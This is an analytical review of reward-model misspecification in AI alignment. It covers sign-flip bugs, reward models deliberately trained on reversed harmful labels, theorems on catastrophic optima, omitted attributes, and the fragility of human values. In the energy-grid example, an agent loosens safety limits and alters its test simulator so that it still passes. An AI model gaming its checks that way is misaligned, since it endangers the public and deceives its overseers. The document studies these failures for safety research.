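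Reversing the reward would usually have produced incoherent text. But the bug also flipped the sign of the KL divergence penalty, so the text stayed fluent. Raters had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon produced nothing else, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output". They were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run, as any worker at a Toyota factory can stop the production line.

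Reversing the sign of a reward function is a tiny change to the code, but it puts the function at the largest possible EPIC distance from the original, so the bug doesn't contradict the regret bounds. It does show that a design can be only a few code changes away from the intended one and still lead to the opposite outcome. The accuracy of the original reward model makes the result worse, since reversing a random function would have produced only nonsense.

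A reversal can also affect only part of what a reward model has learned. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) further trained a leading open reward model on 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions, with the harmful answer marked as better. Before this training, the model never scored the harmful answer higher in 799 test pairs covering eight subjects from law to sport. Afterwards, it did so in 88% of them. Yet its overall score on RewardBench 2 fell only from 83.8 to 78.5, still higher than the score of another leading reward model without the harmful training. Its safety score fell further, from 96.3 to 85.3, so a developer who checked the separate categories would have had some warning.

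Puri and Prakash reversed the labels on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary errors in human judgement would have this effect. When they repeated the procedure with pairs of sound medical answers and marked the more polite one as better, the model scored the harmful answer higher in only 9.5% of the test pairs. The reversed-label experiment does show that two reward models can have similar benchmark scores but rank almost all answers to some questions in opposite order.

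### Tomasik's argument about near misses

Tomasik argues that a near miss with a very powerful AI system could be worse than a wide miss. His example of a wide miss is an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. It would kill everyone, but it would have no particular reason to create beings that can suffer. An AI with almost human values might create enormous numbers of such beings. In one scenario, people ask the AI to fill the universe with happy minds, but its idea of happiness is slightly wrong, and the minds it creates suffer from severe mental illness. In another, a reversed sign makes it maximise what people hate most.

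He quantifies the second scenario with a calculation he calls simplistic. Suppose the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that an AI could create. An AI that opposes suffering can then prevent at most that millionth, but the same AI with the sign of its goal reversed would create the full amount. If the probability of a reversal is above one in a million, giving the AI this goal does more harm than good on average. The calculation doesn't apply in the same way to goals such as maximising happiness, because if happiness is rare by default, an AI that minimises it can't take much away.

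Tomasik concludes that the risk from near misses first rises and then falls as work on aligning AI with human values progresses. The risk is almost zero if nobody tries to give an AI human values, and zero if the attempt succeeds completely. He doesn't claim to know which side of the peak we are on.

He also raises several objections. The curve covers only near misses, and a paperclip maximiser could also cause great suffering, for example by simulating minds in pain because the simulations are useful to it. An AI with nearly human values might at least avoid the worst kinds of agony. It might also misunderstand what makes a being conscious, and so create fewer conscious beings than an AI with exactly human values would. Error-correcting memory, independent teams and routine checks can make a reversed sign less likely. A complete reversal is also easy to notice, as OpenAI's researchers did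 as soon as they looked, provided someone checks the system's behaviour before it can do lasting harm.

The scenario with the unhappy minds is harder to dismiss, because it does not depend on a bug. The reward model could be right about every mind that people have examined and wrong only about new kinds. The Lipschitz bound limits how close such outcomes can be to the best future. On a scale where the best future has a true reward of 1 and an empty universe has 0, a universe full of misery has a negative reward. If the true reward changes by at most L per unit of distance, every future less than 1/L from the best one is better than an empty universe. Beyond that distance, moving towards the best future may make things worse before it makes them better. For a metric such as physical rearrangement, L is so large that the safe distance of 1/L is tiny.

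In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky notes that an AI that maximises human values is close in design to one that minimises them. But outcomes worse than death are a much smaller set than outcomes that merely kill everyone, so he thinks developers can stay well away from any design that could produce them. He considers adding a harmless decoy to the AI's goals, such as an extreme aversion to a particular string of characters on paper, so that an AI with a reversed sign would produce pieces of paper bearing that string instead of misery. He rejects this because the decoy creates the risk of a successor producing that paper, which the AI wants to avoid, so the AI might remove the decoy from its successors.

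Yudkowsky suggests that early advanced systems shouldn't contain a full description of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death. Human raters could give the same label to every outcome that is as bad as death or worse. A system trained on those labels would have less information about which outcomes are worst, so reversing its sign would be less likely to lead to them. The raters at OpenAI did the opposite. They gave explicit text especially low ratings, and training with the sign reversed produced such text. With a single label, however, the reward model can't distinguish between these outcomes when an agent has no better option.

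## Can an almost perfect reward model have a catastrophic optimum, and how likely is one?

A reward model can agree with people about every state except one and still give its highest score to the worst state. Cross and colleagues prove this for several kinds of world, including one where the agent is certain to care about everything that people care about. Their theorems show only that such a reward model exists, while much of the debate about whether human values are fragile is about how often training would produce one.

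### What an optimiser does

The theorems concern two functions over states of the world. The human value function f corresponds to the true reward, and the agent's value function g corresponds to the reward model. An optimiser is any procedure that starts from a probability distribution over states and shifts probability towards states with high g. A number k measures its power. At k = 0 the distribution is unchanged, and raising k never lowers the average of g. As k grows without limit, nearly all the probability must end up on states where g is close to its maximum, and the average of g must approach that maximum.

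The last two conditions differ only if g has no upper or lower limit. An optimiser could then raise the average by giving a tiny probability to ever more valuable states while leaving nearly all the probability on worthless ones. The two conditions are equivalent when scores lie between 0 and 1. For example, if the average score is 0.999, states scoring 0.9 or less have a total probability of at most 1%.

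One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's probability by e^(kg) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose a railway yard has 1,024 settings of its switches, all equally likely at first. The reward model correctly scores 1,023 of them, whose true rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 0.9. The last setting causes a collision and has a true reward of 0, but the model scores it at 1.

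| Power k | Average score | Average true reward | Probability of the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 2.3% |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 11% |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 86% |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 99.9% |

The reward model in the table is catastrophic in the technical sense, because enough optimisation drives the true reward to its lowest value. Moderate optimisation still yields a much higher true reward than none. The definition only describes the limit, so proving that a reward model is catastrophic doesn't establish how far developers can safely optimise it.

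The definition also excludes any reward model that leads to disaster under some optimisers but to a good outcome under others.

### One wrong score in a finite world

Suppose first that there are |X| possible states and that f and g both lie between 0 and 1, where 1 is the best imaginable outcome. Training guarantees that f and g differ on at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues prove that if people rate no state as perfect and don't rate all states the same, a catastrophic reward model can satisfy this bound if and only if β is at least 1/|X|.

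The proof has two cases. If β is below 1/|X|, the two functions can't differ even on one state, so g equals f and optimising it is safe. If β is at least 1/|X|, we can construct g by copying f and raising only the worst state's score to 1. Every other state scores below 1, so the worst state is the only maximum of g, and every optimiser ends up there.

The railway junction with two switches, where the model wrongly scored the collision at 1.0, is the smallest interesting case. It has four states, so a guarantee would have to rule out a disagreement rate of 1/4. With 20 switches there are about a million states, and the guarantee would have to rule out a rate of about one in a million. Random testing is impractical for establishing a rate that low. If a test finds no disagreement in n randomly chosen states, we can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. The test would therefore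 need about three times as many samples as there are states, which is more work than checking every state once.

The result is less severe if people consider some states perfect. Suppose they give 50 out of 1,000 states a true reward of 1. A reward model that only raises the worst state to 1 creates a tie between 51 states, and some optimisers will choose a good one. To be catastrophic, the model must also lower the scores of all 50 perfect states. That requires 51 errors, so a disagreement rate below 5.1% rules out a catastrophic optimum. In general, the threshold is one more than the number of perfect states, divided by |X|, as long as f takes at least three different values.

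A rate below that threshold doesn't make the model safe. In the 51-state tie, a Boltzmann optimiser that starts with equal probabilities ends up in the worst state about 2% of the time. This doesn't meet the definition of a catastrophe, but few people would accept a 2% chance of losing everything.

Like accuracy on test pairs, the disagreement rate counts small and large errors equally. A reward model with tiny errors on every state would get the worst possible score, even though its optimum is harmless. The theorem therefore mainly shows that the frequency of errors is a poor guide to how dangerous they are.

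### A spike in a continuous world

In the continuous version, a state is a point in an n-dimensional cube, such as the positions of a fixed number of atoms in a box. Value functions are continuous and reach both 0 and 1 somewhere. Training guarantees that when testers sample states from some probability density, the probability of a disagreement larger than α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that however small α and β are, and whatever f is, some catastrophic reward model passes this test.

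To build one, they first compress the extremes of f slightly, so that no score is very close to 0 or 1. They then add a narrow spike that rises to 1 at the worst state and a narrow dip that falls to 0 at some other state, because every value function in this version has to reach both ends of the scale. Outside the spike and the dip, the scores are within α of the true values. Narrowing both features makes the probability of sampling a point inside them as small as we like, while the spike remains the unique maximum. If the world has one dimension, testers sample it uniformly, and β is 0.001, then a spike and a dip that each extend less than 0.00025 to either side are narrow enough.

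The spike has to be very steep, with a slope of about 4,000 in this example. A Lipschitz assumption would rule out such a spike by limiting how fast scores and true rewards can change, but it helps little when the world has many dimensions.

Always including the worst state in the test would help only a little. The reward model would have to score that state correctly, so it couldn't be fully catastrophic. But the spike could be right next to that state, where the true reward is almost as low.

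Cross and colleagues call this reward model "not particularly natural". They expect that, given a strong guarantee, the most natural reward models would be well aligned with people.

### When the reward model leaves something out

A more natural kind of error is to ignore something that people care about. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes how this can go wrong without any spike. In its model, a state consists of L attributes, such as health, safety and wealth, and people always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. The agent maximises a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of those attributes.

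If the agent's search settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the agent could lower it without reducing the proxy score and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four quantities, and limited resources keep the sum of their squares at or below 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy, because diversity and well-being are hard to measure.

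Suppose the system starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being, for a total of 16. Shifting resources to revenue and engagement helps at first, and the total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are 5. But the proxy keeps rising after that. It peaks when revenue and engagement are about 7.1 each and the other two are 0, and the total is then 14.1, less than at the start.

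A drop from 20 to 14.1 is a catastrophe only if zero well-being counts as one. The main theorem covers larger losses. If an omitted attribute can fall far enough, optimising the proxy will eventually push people's utility below any given level. The theorem also requires a condition on the trade-offs, which is roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable.

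Suppose there are two attributes, a and b, with a true utility of a + b, and resources allow any combination with e^a + e^b ≤ 2. The best state is a = b = 0. If a proxy counts only a, an agent maximising it will keep lowering b for ever smaller gains in a. Lowering b from 0 to −1 raises a by 0.49. Lowering it from −10 to −20 raises a by only 0.00002, so true utility falls by almost 10. True utility can fall without limit if b has no minimum.

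The condition fails if the attributes are perfect substitutes. If people care only about the sum a + b, and resources limit only that sum, the agent can move everything from b to a without harm. Omitting an attribute therefore does the most harm when people need at least some of every attribute.

This model is relevant to reward models that look accurate, because ignoring an attribute that hardly varies in the training comparisons barely affects the test error. For example, people comparing a chatbot's answers never see a pair in which only one answer leaves the air breathable. A reward model fitted to those comparisons might give breathable air no weight and still have excellent accuracy.

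But the result depends heavily on several assumptions. The agent must push the proxy to its limit, the omitted attribute must compete with the others for resources, and that attribute's minimum must be terrible. In practice, some attributes rise and fall together, so a proxy can protect attributes it leaves out. For example, a hospital that maximises survival has to keep its air clean. The meta-review from NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that accepted *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), credits the paper with formalising an important issue in a new way. It also records concerns that the conditions are not very transparent and that the results may not apply to current real-world settings.

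Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also studied what happens if people can step in. If the agent leaves all the omitted attributes unchanged, increasing a proxy that matches true utility for the others also increases true utility. People can also replace the proxy at regular intervals with one based on the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require. This guarantees an improvement at every step if the agent doesn't waste resources and doesn't change the world too quickly for people to react. If the agent can waste resources, it might sacrifice a huge amount of one attribute for a tiny gain in another before anyone can respond, and the only safe policy is to switch it off at once.

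### When the weights are wrong

According to Cross and colleagues, Neth (2026) found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's work insightful but objected that it considers only "subset proxies", which simplify human values by omitting attributes. A proxy could also respond to every attribute and still be simpler than the true value function, for instance by using a cruder rule for trading them off. Neth considers such proxies equally worth studying.

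Cross and colleagues took up this suggestion. In their third kind of world, training guarantees that the agent's value function rises with every attribute that people care about, but the agent may trade the attributes off differently than people would. Such an agent always heads for the Pareto frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. If the possible states are bounded, then by the theorem a reward model of this kind can drive the true value down to η or below if and only if some state on the frontier is worth η or less to people.

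One of their examples is a restaurant where an agent decides how many meals to serve and how good the ingredients should be. People and the agent both care about the number of meals and customer satisfaction. The frontier runs from a few excellent meals to many terrible ones. For each point on the frontier, including the one with minimum satisfaction, some reward model that rewards both attributes gives that point the highest score.

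A fully catastrophic result requires an odd set of possible states. The state that is best for the agent must also be the worst for people, so no other state can be lower in every attribute. The paper gives a diamond-shaped region as an example and says that such shapes aren't very natural.

How wrong the weights have to be to cause a bad outcome matters more in practice. Suppose true value is 2a + b, the agent maximises a + 2b, and the possible states satisfy a² + b² ≤ 1. The agent has swapped the weights of the two attributes, but it still obtains 80% of the maximum possible true value.

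There is a general bound for weighted sums. Suppose no attribute can be negative and each of the agent's weights is within a fraction ε of the true one. The agent's score for any state is then between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times its true value. The state x̂ that it picks scores at least as high as the best state x*, so

f(x̂) ≥ f(x*) × (1 − ε)/(1 + ε).

If every weight is within 10% of the true one, people get at least 82% of the best possible value, however hard the agent optimises. If a weight can be off by 100%, as when an attribute is omitted, the bound falls to zero. So in this simple setting, a reward model is fairly safe to maximise when all its weights are slightly wrong, but may not be when one is completely wrong. The bound doesn't apply to values that aren't sums. If people need both food and water, for example, a world with plenty of one and none of the other is worthless.

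### From existence to likelihood

To say how likely a catastrophic reward model is, we need a probability distribution over the reward models that training might produce. Cross and colleagues don't provide one, and they note that an optimist can read their theorems as showing only that catastrophic reward models exist.

Suppose a million states have true rewards of at most 0.9, and the reward model scores them all correctly except for 100 chosen at random, which get random scores between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of the 100 scores above 0.9 is more than 99.99%, so the highest-scoring state is almost certainly one of them. With only one wrong score in the million, the chance of a score above 0.9 is 10%. When a wrongly scored state comes top, it is a random state, so the outcome is about as bad as a typical state. In the theorem the top-scoring state is the worst one, but with random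 errors that almost never happens.

But the errors of a neural network are not scattered at random. Cross and colleagues mention evidence that machine learning favours simple functions, and suggest modelling this with a simplicity prior, which halves a function's probability for each bit added to its shortest description. If it takes 20 bits to add an exception for the worst state to a correct description of human values, the resulting function is about a million times less likely than the correct one. This is less reassuring if the worst state is easy to describe, as "both trains turn" is. The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in, so the choice of language can make any given function likely or unlikely. Nobody knows which language would reflect the biases of an actual training process.

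In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) avoid this problem by treating the true reward as random and asking how much information about it a safe reward model must contain. They compare a robot controlled by an untrained network with a superintelligent robot that maximises the score of an untrained reward model. The first will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second will do everything it can to reach some arbitrary state of the world, which may look nothing like the present one. They call an outcome catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold set between the values of these two outcomes, so catastrophes in their model result from the agent's competence.

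Their theorem gives a minimum for the number of bits about the true reward that a safe reward model must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V ‖ v).

V is the safety threshold, and v is slightly above the value of maximising an arbitrary reward. D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities V and v, which is roughly the number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome. The first safe outcome on a list may be unattainable, so the reward model has to identify about 1/p safe outcomes, which is the reason for dividing by p.

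Marklund and colleagues apply this to an AI system that maintains the software of an energy grid. In this example, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs, which could take terabytes to write down. They conclude that specifying a safe reward is not feasible, because the agent would need a list of perhaps millions or billions of such outcomes.

This minimum depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If V is 0.5, v is 0.001 and p is one in a billion, it is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. Each comparison conveys at most one bit, so developers couldn't get that much information from comparisons alone. But text written by people also contains information about what they value, and there are many terabytes of it. Writing down one exact outcome may take terabytes, but if one outcome in a trillion trillion is safe, about 80 bits are enough to pick out a safe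 one.

The theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that people dislike one blackout would then not help a reward model predict whether they dislike any other, which rules out generalisation, the main strength of machine learning. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes form groups with the same reward and only the rewards of different groups are independent. They argue that the minimum hardly changes, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar outcomes probably are too.

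That is plausible for narrow groups but not for broad ones. "The lights stay on all year" covers an enormous number of different records, and a capable agent could nearly always bring about one of them. In that case p is close to 1, and the long list is unnecessary. How much the theorem applies to real reward models depends partly on how well human judgements about one kind of outcome predict judgements about very different kinds. If they are good predictors, a modest amount of data could be enough.

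### Is human value fragile?

Long before these theorems, Yudkowsky argued in his essay *Value is Fragile* that a future shaped by almost the right values could be worthless. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, quotes its central claim: "A single blow and all value shatters." An AI system with every human value except our dislike of boredom might work out the best possible experience and replay it for ever. A system that lacked only our concern for contact with reality might put everyone into machines that simulate a happy life. One that didn't care about consciousness might fill the universe with things that behave like flourishing people but feel nothing.

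These cases fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Each omits one attribute, and maximising the rest of the value function then diverts resources from it. They also depend on value not being a sum. If a future without consciousness is worth nothing, no amount of knowledge or beauty can make up for the loss.

Carlsmith notes Katja Grace's objection that these are quite specific ways of being slightly wrong. Someone listing human values might forget consciousness, just as someone describing a face from memory might forget the nostrils. A neural network trained on millions of photos makes different mistakes. It may get the ears or the light slightly wrong, but the result is still clearly a face. If learned values are like learned faces, we might lose a little of everything we value through their errors, and the bound for slightly wrong weights would be a better guide than the theorem about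 omitted attributes.

A weakness of the comparison with faces is that an image generator normally produces a typical image, whereas the agent in Yudkowsky's argument looks for the highest-scoring one. When researchers generated images to maximise a classifier's score, many were unrecognisable, and keeping the search close to natural images improved the results. So the comparison mainly supports systems that imitate good outcomes. It would also support maximisers if the highest-scoring images from an unrestricted search became reliably recognisable as networks improved. If those images stayed full of artefacts even for networks that classify ordinary photos perfectly, that would support Yudkowsky's argument.

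Yudkowsky also made a broader claim that doesn't depend on missing attributes. Carlsmith quotes him as saying that if we take an exact, 1,000-byte description of worthwhile happiness and start to mutate it, the value of the result falls off rapidly. This may be true of random mutations, since changing one byte of a computer program usually breaks it. But training repeatedly adjusts a function to fit human judgements, so it would not keep a change that ruins the function on familiar cases.

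Fragility is a measure of sensitivity, so we can't say how fragile values are without saying what changes and what happens next. Suppose that near the best state, the true reward is 1 − 50x² − 0.0005y². Moving 0.1 along x loses half of the value, while moving 10 along y loses only a twentieth. Values are therefore fragile to errors that move the optimum along x, but robust to errors that move it along y. If physical limits keep x fixed, values are hardly fragile.

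The effect of an error also depends on the system that acts on it. A maximiser pushes the error to the extreme, while a quantiliser, which picks at random among the better options, doesn't. Two people can agree on how wrong a reward model is and still disagree about fragility, because one imagines a single AI system that reshapes the world at once and the other imagines many systems that people keep correcting. They disagree about how AI will develop, which no theorem about value functions can settle.

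### Extreme optimisation and unchecked power

Carlsmith looked for a general argument that slightly wrong values lead to worthless futures, and the closest he found is extremal Goodhart. If a powerful optimiser searches a space so large that the wrong value function no longer correlates with the right one, the highest-scoring state is no better, on average, than a random state. Most people would consider a random arrangement of matter worthless.

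He doesn't consider this argument airtight, and says we need to know much more about when and why the correlation breaks down. The argument in effect depends on heavy-tailed errors, since small, normally distributed errors would let the true reward keep rising with the score. Measuring the tails of the errors in actual reward models under hard search would therefore test it directly.

Carlsmith mainly objects that the argument proves too much. Nothing in it is specific to AI, so it should also apply to differences between people. He knows people who think endlessly repeated bliss would be a fine future, and others who attach less importance to consciousness than Yudkowsky does. If *Value is Fragile* is right, their ideal futures would be worth almost nothing to him. Taken to the limit, the argument implies that nobody can trust anyone else with the future, or even the slightly different person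 they would be after reading a good book.

He also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city centre and then separate. Utilitarians and religious believers agree that we should give to charity and not steal from the poor, but if each group reshaped the universe according to its theory, the results would have little in common. Similarly, two reward models may agree on all the ordinary comparisons because developers fitted both to those comparisons, and this agreement is little evidence of what would happen if an agent optimised either model much further.

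We could conclude that human values are fragile even with respect to each other. But Carlsmith himself thinks that a great many people would create a future far better than one full of paperclips. If he is right, some differences in values do not lead to catastrophe even under extreme optimisation, and anyone making the argument has to explain why a reward model's errors would be worse than the differences between people. The explanation may be that people share bodies, brains and cultures, but this has to be tested, and nobody has measured how large a difference is too large.

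People can also live together without sharing exactly the same values, because none of them has the power to rearrange the universe. On Carlsmith's account, much of the problem comes from the argument's assumption that an agent has this power, turns its values into a consistent function and optimises without limit. Laws, competition and elections exist partly to prevent any one person from gaining that much power.

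This changes the question from whether a reward model is exactly right to whether people can still correct it. If an AI system gains influence slowly, the outcome depends on how strongly its errors push the world in a bad direction and how quickly people notice and respond. Corporations and political parties also pursue goals that differ from what most people want, and other institutions partly keep them in check. This view would be stronger with evidence that developers find and fix errors faster than their systems gain influence, and weaker if systems began to act on errors before anyone could detect them or interfered with correction.

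Carlsmith points out that a balance of power isn't enough by itself. If a thousand powerful AI systems check each other but none cares about people, the result may be no better for us than a single ruler. Somebody with decent values has to keep enough power to protect them. One reader of the essay replied that an additional powerful being with different values doesn't necessarily make us worse off. If it always did, ordinary population growth would be bad for each of us, which the reader thinks is false. The reader allowed that this could change if the AI systems were warlike or formed a coalition against humans.

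### Do models trained on human data learn what people mean?

Early discussions of fragile values often imagined a programmer writing a goal in code. That picture is less relevant now that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. If we describe a plan to replace everyone's life with one endlessly repeated pleasant moment, a good model can explain why most people would object. A reward model built on such a language model starts with the concepts it has already learned, so a few thousand comparisons may be enough to select the right ones.

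There is a theoretical reason to expect catastrophic optima to be rare. Some concepts, such as "tree", help almost anyone predict the world, so different learners may arrive at similar versions of them. If what people value is one of these concepts, or a simple combination of them, a reward model could learn it with small, spread-out errors. Training would then rarely produce a spike in reward at the worst state, because no concept useful for prediction has a spike like that.

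However, people agree more easily about trees than about values. We can check whether something is a tree, but people often don't know what they would want in a situation nobody has faced. For example, they disagree about whether a larger population is better if everyone is equally happy, and their choices in everyday comparisons don't settle the question. Learning human concepts perfectly doesn't help where those concepts are vague. A reward model still has to assign some reward in these cases, and an agent that plans for the distant future may act on it.

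A language model's knowledge also helps only if it affects the scores that the agent maximises. A reward model may respond mostly to confident tone and length, even if the network it is built on contains everything needed to recognise a bad outcome. Asking the language model about ethics tests only its knowledge, so to test the reward model we have to look at what it ranks highest.

Researchers disagree about how much confidence is enough. Some predict that richer data will bring learned concepts close enough to human ones. Others compare AI safety to building the largest bridge in the world. An engineer would want a calculation for that bridge and wouldn't rely on most earlier bridges having stayed up. We have no such calculation for values, because nobody knows how to verify that a network's concept matches ours outside the cases we have checked. A good prediction may be enough to decide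 which research to fund, but we need more than that before starting a system that nobody can stop.

Experiments could still narrow the gap. One could search as hard as possible for the outcomes that a reward model scores highest, describe them in detail and ask people to judge them after careful thought. If people liked nearly all of them, and the result held as the search became stronger and the outcomes stranger, a catastrophic optimum would look much less likely. Agreement between different models is also informative, but mainly if they learned from different data. The outputs of the robust image classifiers that Reznik and colleagues tested only partly matched people's judgements of difficult images, so a maximiser could still find a state that the network scores highly but people don't consider good.

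## Are most states unlike the training data catastrophic for people?

If a reward model's errors send an agent to an unfamiliar state, the harm depends on what such states are like. Most random arrangements of matter would almost certainly be terrible for people, since hardly any contain living people. But an agent doesn't choose arrangements of matter at random, and it is much harder to show that most of the states a capable agent would bring about are terrible for people.

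### Most by what measure?

There is no given list of world states to count, so to say what most states are like, we need a measure, which is a rule that gives each set of states a weight. Even giving every state the same weight isn't neutral, because the result depends on how we describe the states.

Suppose we know only that an agent will set the Earth's average temperature somewhere between 3 kelvin, about as cold as outer space, and 10 million kelvin, about as hot as the core of a star. Let's say people can survive averages from −20°C to 40°C. If every kelvin is equally likely, the chance of survival is 0.0006%. If every doubling of the temperature is equally likely, the chance is 1.4%, more than 2,000 times as high. Most temperatures are lethal on either measure, but neither accounts for the possibility that the agent has no reason to change the temperature.

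The blog post *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to illustrate the problem. Someone draws a random chord across a circle, and we want the probability that it is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside. If they connect two random points on the circumference, the probability is 1/3. If they pick a random point on a random radius and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If they pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4. Each method spreads probability evenly over a different set of options, so the question has no answer until we know how the person chooses the chord.

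The claim about unfamiliar states needs a similar explanation of how the agent gets there.

| States we count | Are most of them catastrophic? |
|---|---|
| All arrangements of matter | Almost certainly |
| States that random actions lead to | Usually not, because random actions achieve little |
| States a capable agent reaches by maximising an arbitrary reward | Probably, if the agent is powerful enough |
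| States a capable agent reaches by maximising a trained reward model | Unknown, because it depends on how the model generalises |

### Many conditions at once

One argument that most unfamiliar states are catastrophic is that people need many things at once, including oxygen, drinkable water and a bearable temperature. Suppose there are 20 such conditions, and each has a 90% chance of holding in an unfamiliar state, independently of the others. The chance that all 20 hold is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. With 50 conditions it is 0.5%, and with 100 it is about one in 38,000. States in which people live well are rarer still, because a good life requires more than survival.

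These numbers depend heavily on the assumption that the conditions are independent. Suppose all 20 conditions hold in half of unfamiliar states, and each has an independent 80% chance of holding in the other half. Each condition still holds in 90% of unfamiliar states, but all 20 now hold together in 51% of them.

The changes an agent makes are likely to be correlated in this way. A new type of bridge may be unlike anything in the training data, but it leaves the air and water unchanged. An agent that covered the planet with computers would violate nearly every condition at once. The argument therefore applies mainly to changes large enough to affect most of what people depend on. An agent that makes such changes will preserve a condition if its reward model values that condition or its plans depend on it, and otherwise only by luck.

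### A world that people have already arranged

People have also spent thousands of years arranging their surroundings to suit themselves, so changes to features that a reward model ignores will tend to make things worse. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues used this idea in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) to help robots work out what people want. In their example, Alice asks a household robot to go to a purple door but forgets to mention a vase in the way. The robot can see that the vase is intact even though Alice has been walking around the room, which suggests that she has been avoiding it.

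Suppose someone who didn't care about the vase would have a one-in-three chance of breaking it each time they crossed the room. The vase would then have only a 1.7% chance of surviving ten crossings. If the robot initially assigned a 50% probability to Alice caring about the vase, it should now assign 98%. It learns much less about whether she likes walking on the carpet, because the carpet would look the same either way.

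The algorithm that Shah and colleagues developed applies this reasoning to whole reward functions. It looks for the reward function that makes the present state most probable, where

p(present state | reward) = sum of p(history | reward) over all histories that end in that state.

The algorithm assumes that people nearly always choose the best action when it is much better than the others, but act almost at random when the difference is small.

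The same idea explains why careless changes tend to do harm. In a random state, a small change to some feature is about as likely to help as to hurt. But if people have already made a state as good as they can, no change they could make would improve it.

Change isn't always harmful, though. One of the test environments contains a toy train that runs around a track. An agent penalized for any deviation from the initial state immediately breaks the train to keep its position from changing. In another environment, the train runs on batteries, and Alice has used one of the original two. The algorithm infers that she wants the train to keep running, so the robot puts in the second battery even if its only explicit instruction is to go to the door. An agent that avoids side effects leaves the battery where it is, and the train stops. Alice prefers the state with no batteries left, even though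 it is new.

The method fails if the vase stands somewhere Alice had no reason to go. If the robot knows where she started, it can infer that the vase would be intact whether or not she cared about it, so it gives the vase almost no weight and breaks it on the way to the door. Many of the features that an advanced AI system could change are like this vase. Nobody has ever been able to remove the atmosphere, so its presence isn't evidence that people want to keep it, but they evolved in it and would die without it.

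Shah and colleagues tested the idea only in small simulated environments, with features they defined by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended it to simulated robots with learned features. The algorithm could reproduce a particular skill after observing a single state from an expert's policy for that skill.

This argument supports the claim that ignoring what people care about usually does some harm, which is weaker than the claim that most states unlike the training data are catastrophic. The harm may be as small as a broken vase. Some changes would also benefit people, such as eliminating many diseases, because the world isn't fully arranged to suit them.

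### Why competence could make things worse

The strongest case that unfamiliar states would be catastrophic is about the states a capable agent reaches when it pursues the wrong goal. Marklund and colleagues compare an untrained robot with a superintelligent one pursuing an arbitrary goal. To define these two baselines more generally, they call a policy or reward function uninformed if it is statistically independent of both the true reward and the environment.

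The contemporary value, V₀, is the highest average true reward that an uninformed policy can get. The primordial value, V̄, is the highest average true reward that results from competently maximising an uninformed reward function. Marklund and colleagues are interested in situations where V₀ is much higher than V̄. The safety threshold V†, below which they call performance catastrophic, has to satisfy

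V̄ + σ̄/2 ≤ V† ≤ V₀.

Here σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward when the agent maximises the best uninformed reward function. An agent could do even worse than V̄, for example by deliberately minimising the true reward.

In their energy grid example, the contemporary value is the value of the grid as people run it today. A coding agent that acted at random would hardly affect this value, because even writing a change that the operators would accept takes some skill. But suppose a highly capable agent gets a reward for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent can reduce them by loosening the limits, and it can alter the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. This creates a serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

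Counting policies and outcomes separately shows how V₀ could be so much higher than V̄. Suppose 1,000 programs could control a robot. With 991 of them the robot falls over and lies still, and each of the other nine leads to a different strange state of the world. A randomly chosen program is harmless 99% of the time. But there are only ten outcomes, so an agent that scores each outcome at random, and is competent enough to find a program that achieves the highest-scoring one, will end up in a strange state 90% of the time.

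Incompetence is safe in this model because random actions do little damage. That is plausible for an untrained robot in an empty room, but less so for a program that sends random commands to a chemical plant.

### How many bits a safe reward model needs

With these definitions, the minimum number of bits about the true reward that a safe reward model must contain is given by

bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2).

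As before, D is a KL divergence and p is a capable agent's best average chance of bringing about any particular outcome.

A simplified version of the proof shows why the required number of bits can be so large. Suppose every outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. One outcome in 1,000 is safe, and nothing about an outcome indicates whether it is safe. The outcomes also fall randomly into 1,000 groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group, but developers don't know which one when they fit the reward model, so p is 1/1,000.

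The agent will pick the highest-scoring outcome in whichever group it can reach. If the reward model contains no information, this outcome has a 0.1% chance of being safe. To raise the chance to 90%, the model needs at least

D(0.9 ‖ 0.001) = 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.001) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.999) ≈ 8.5 bits

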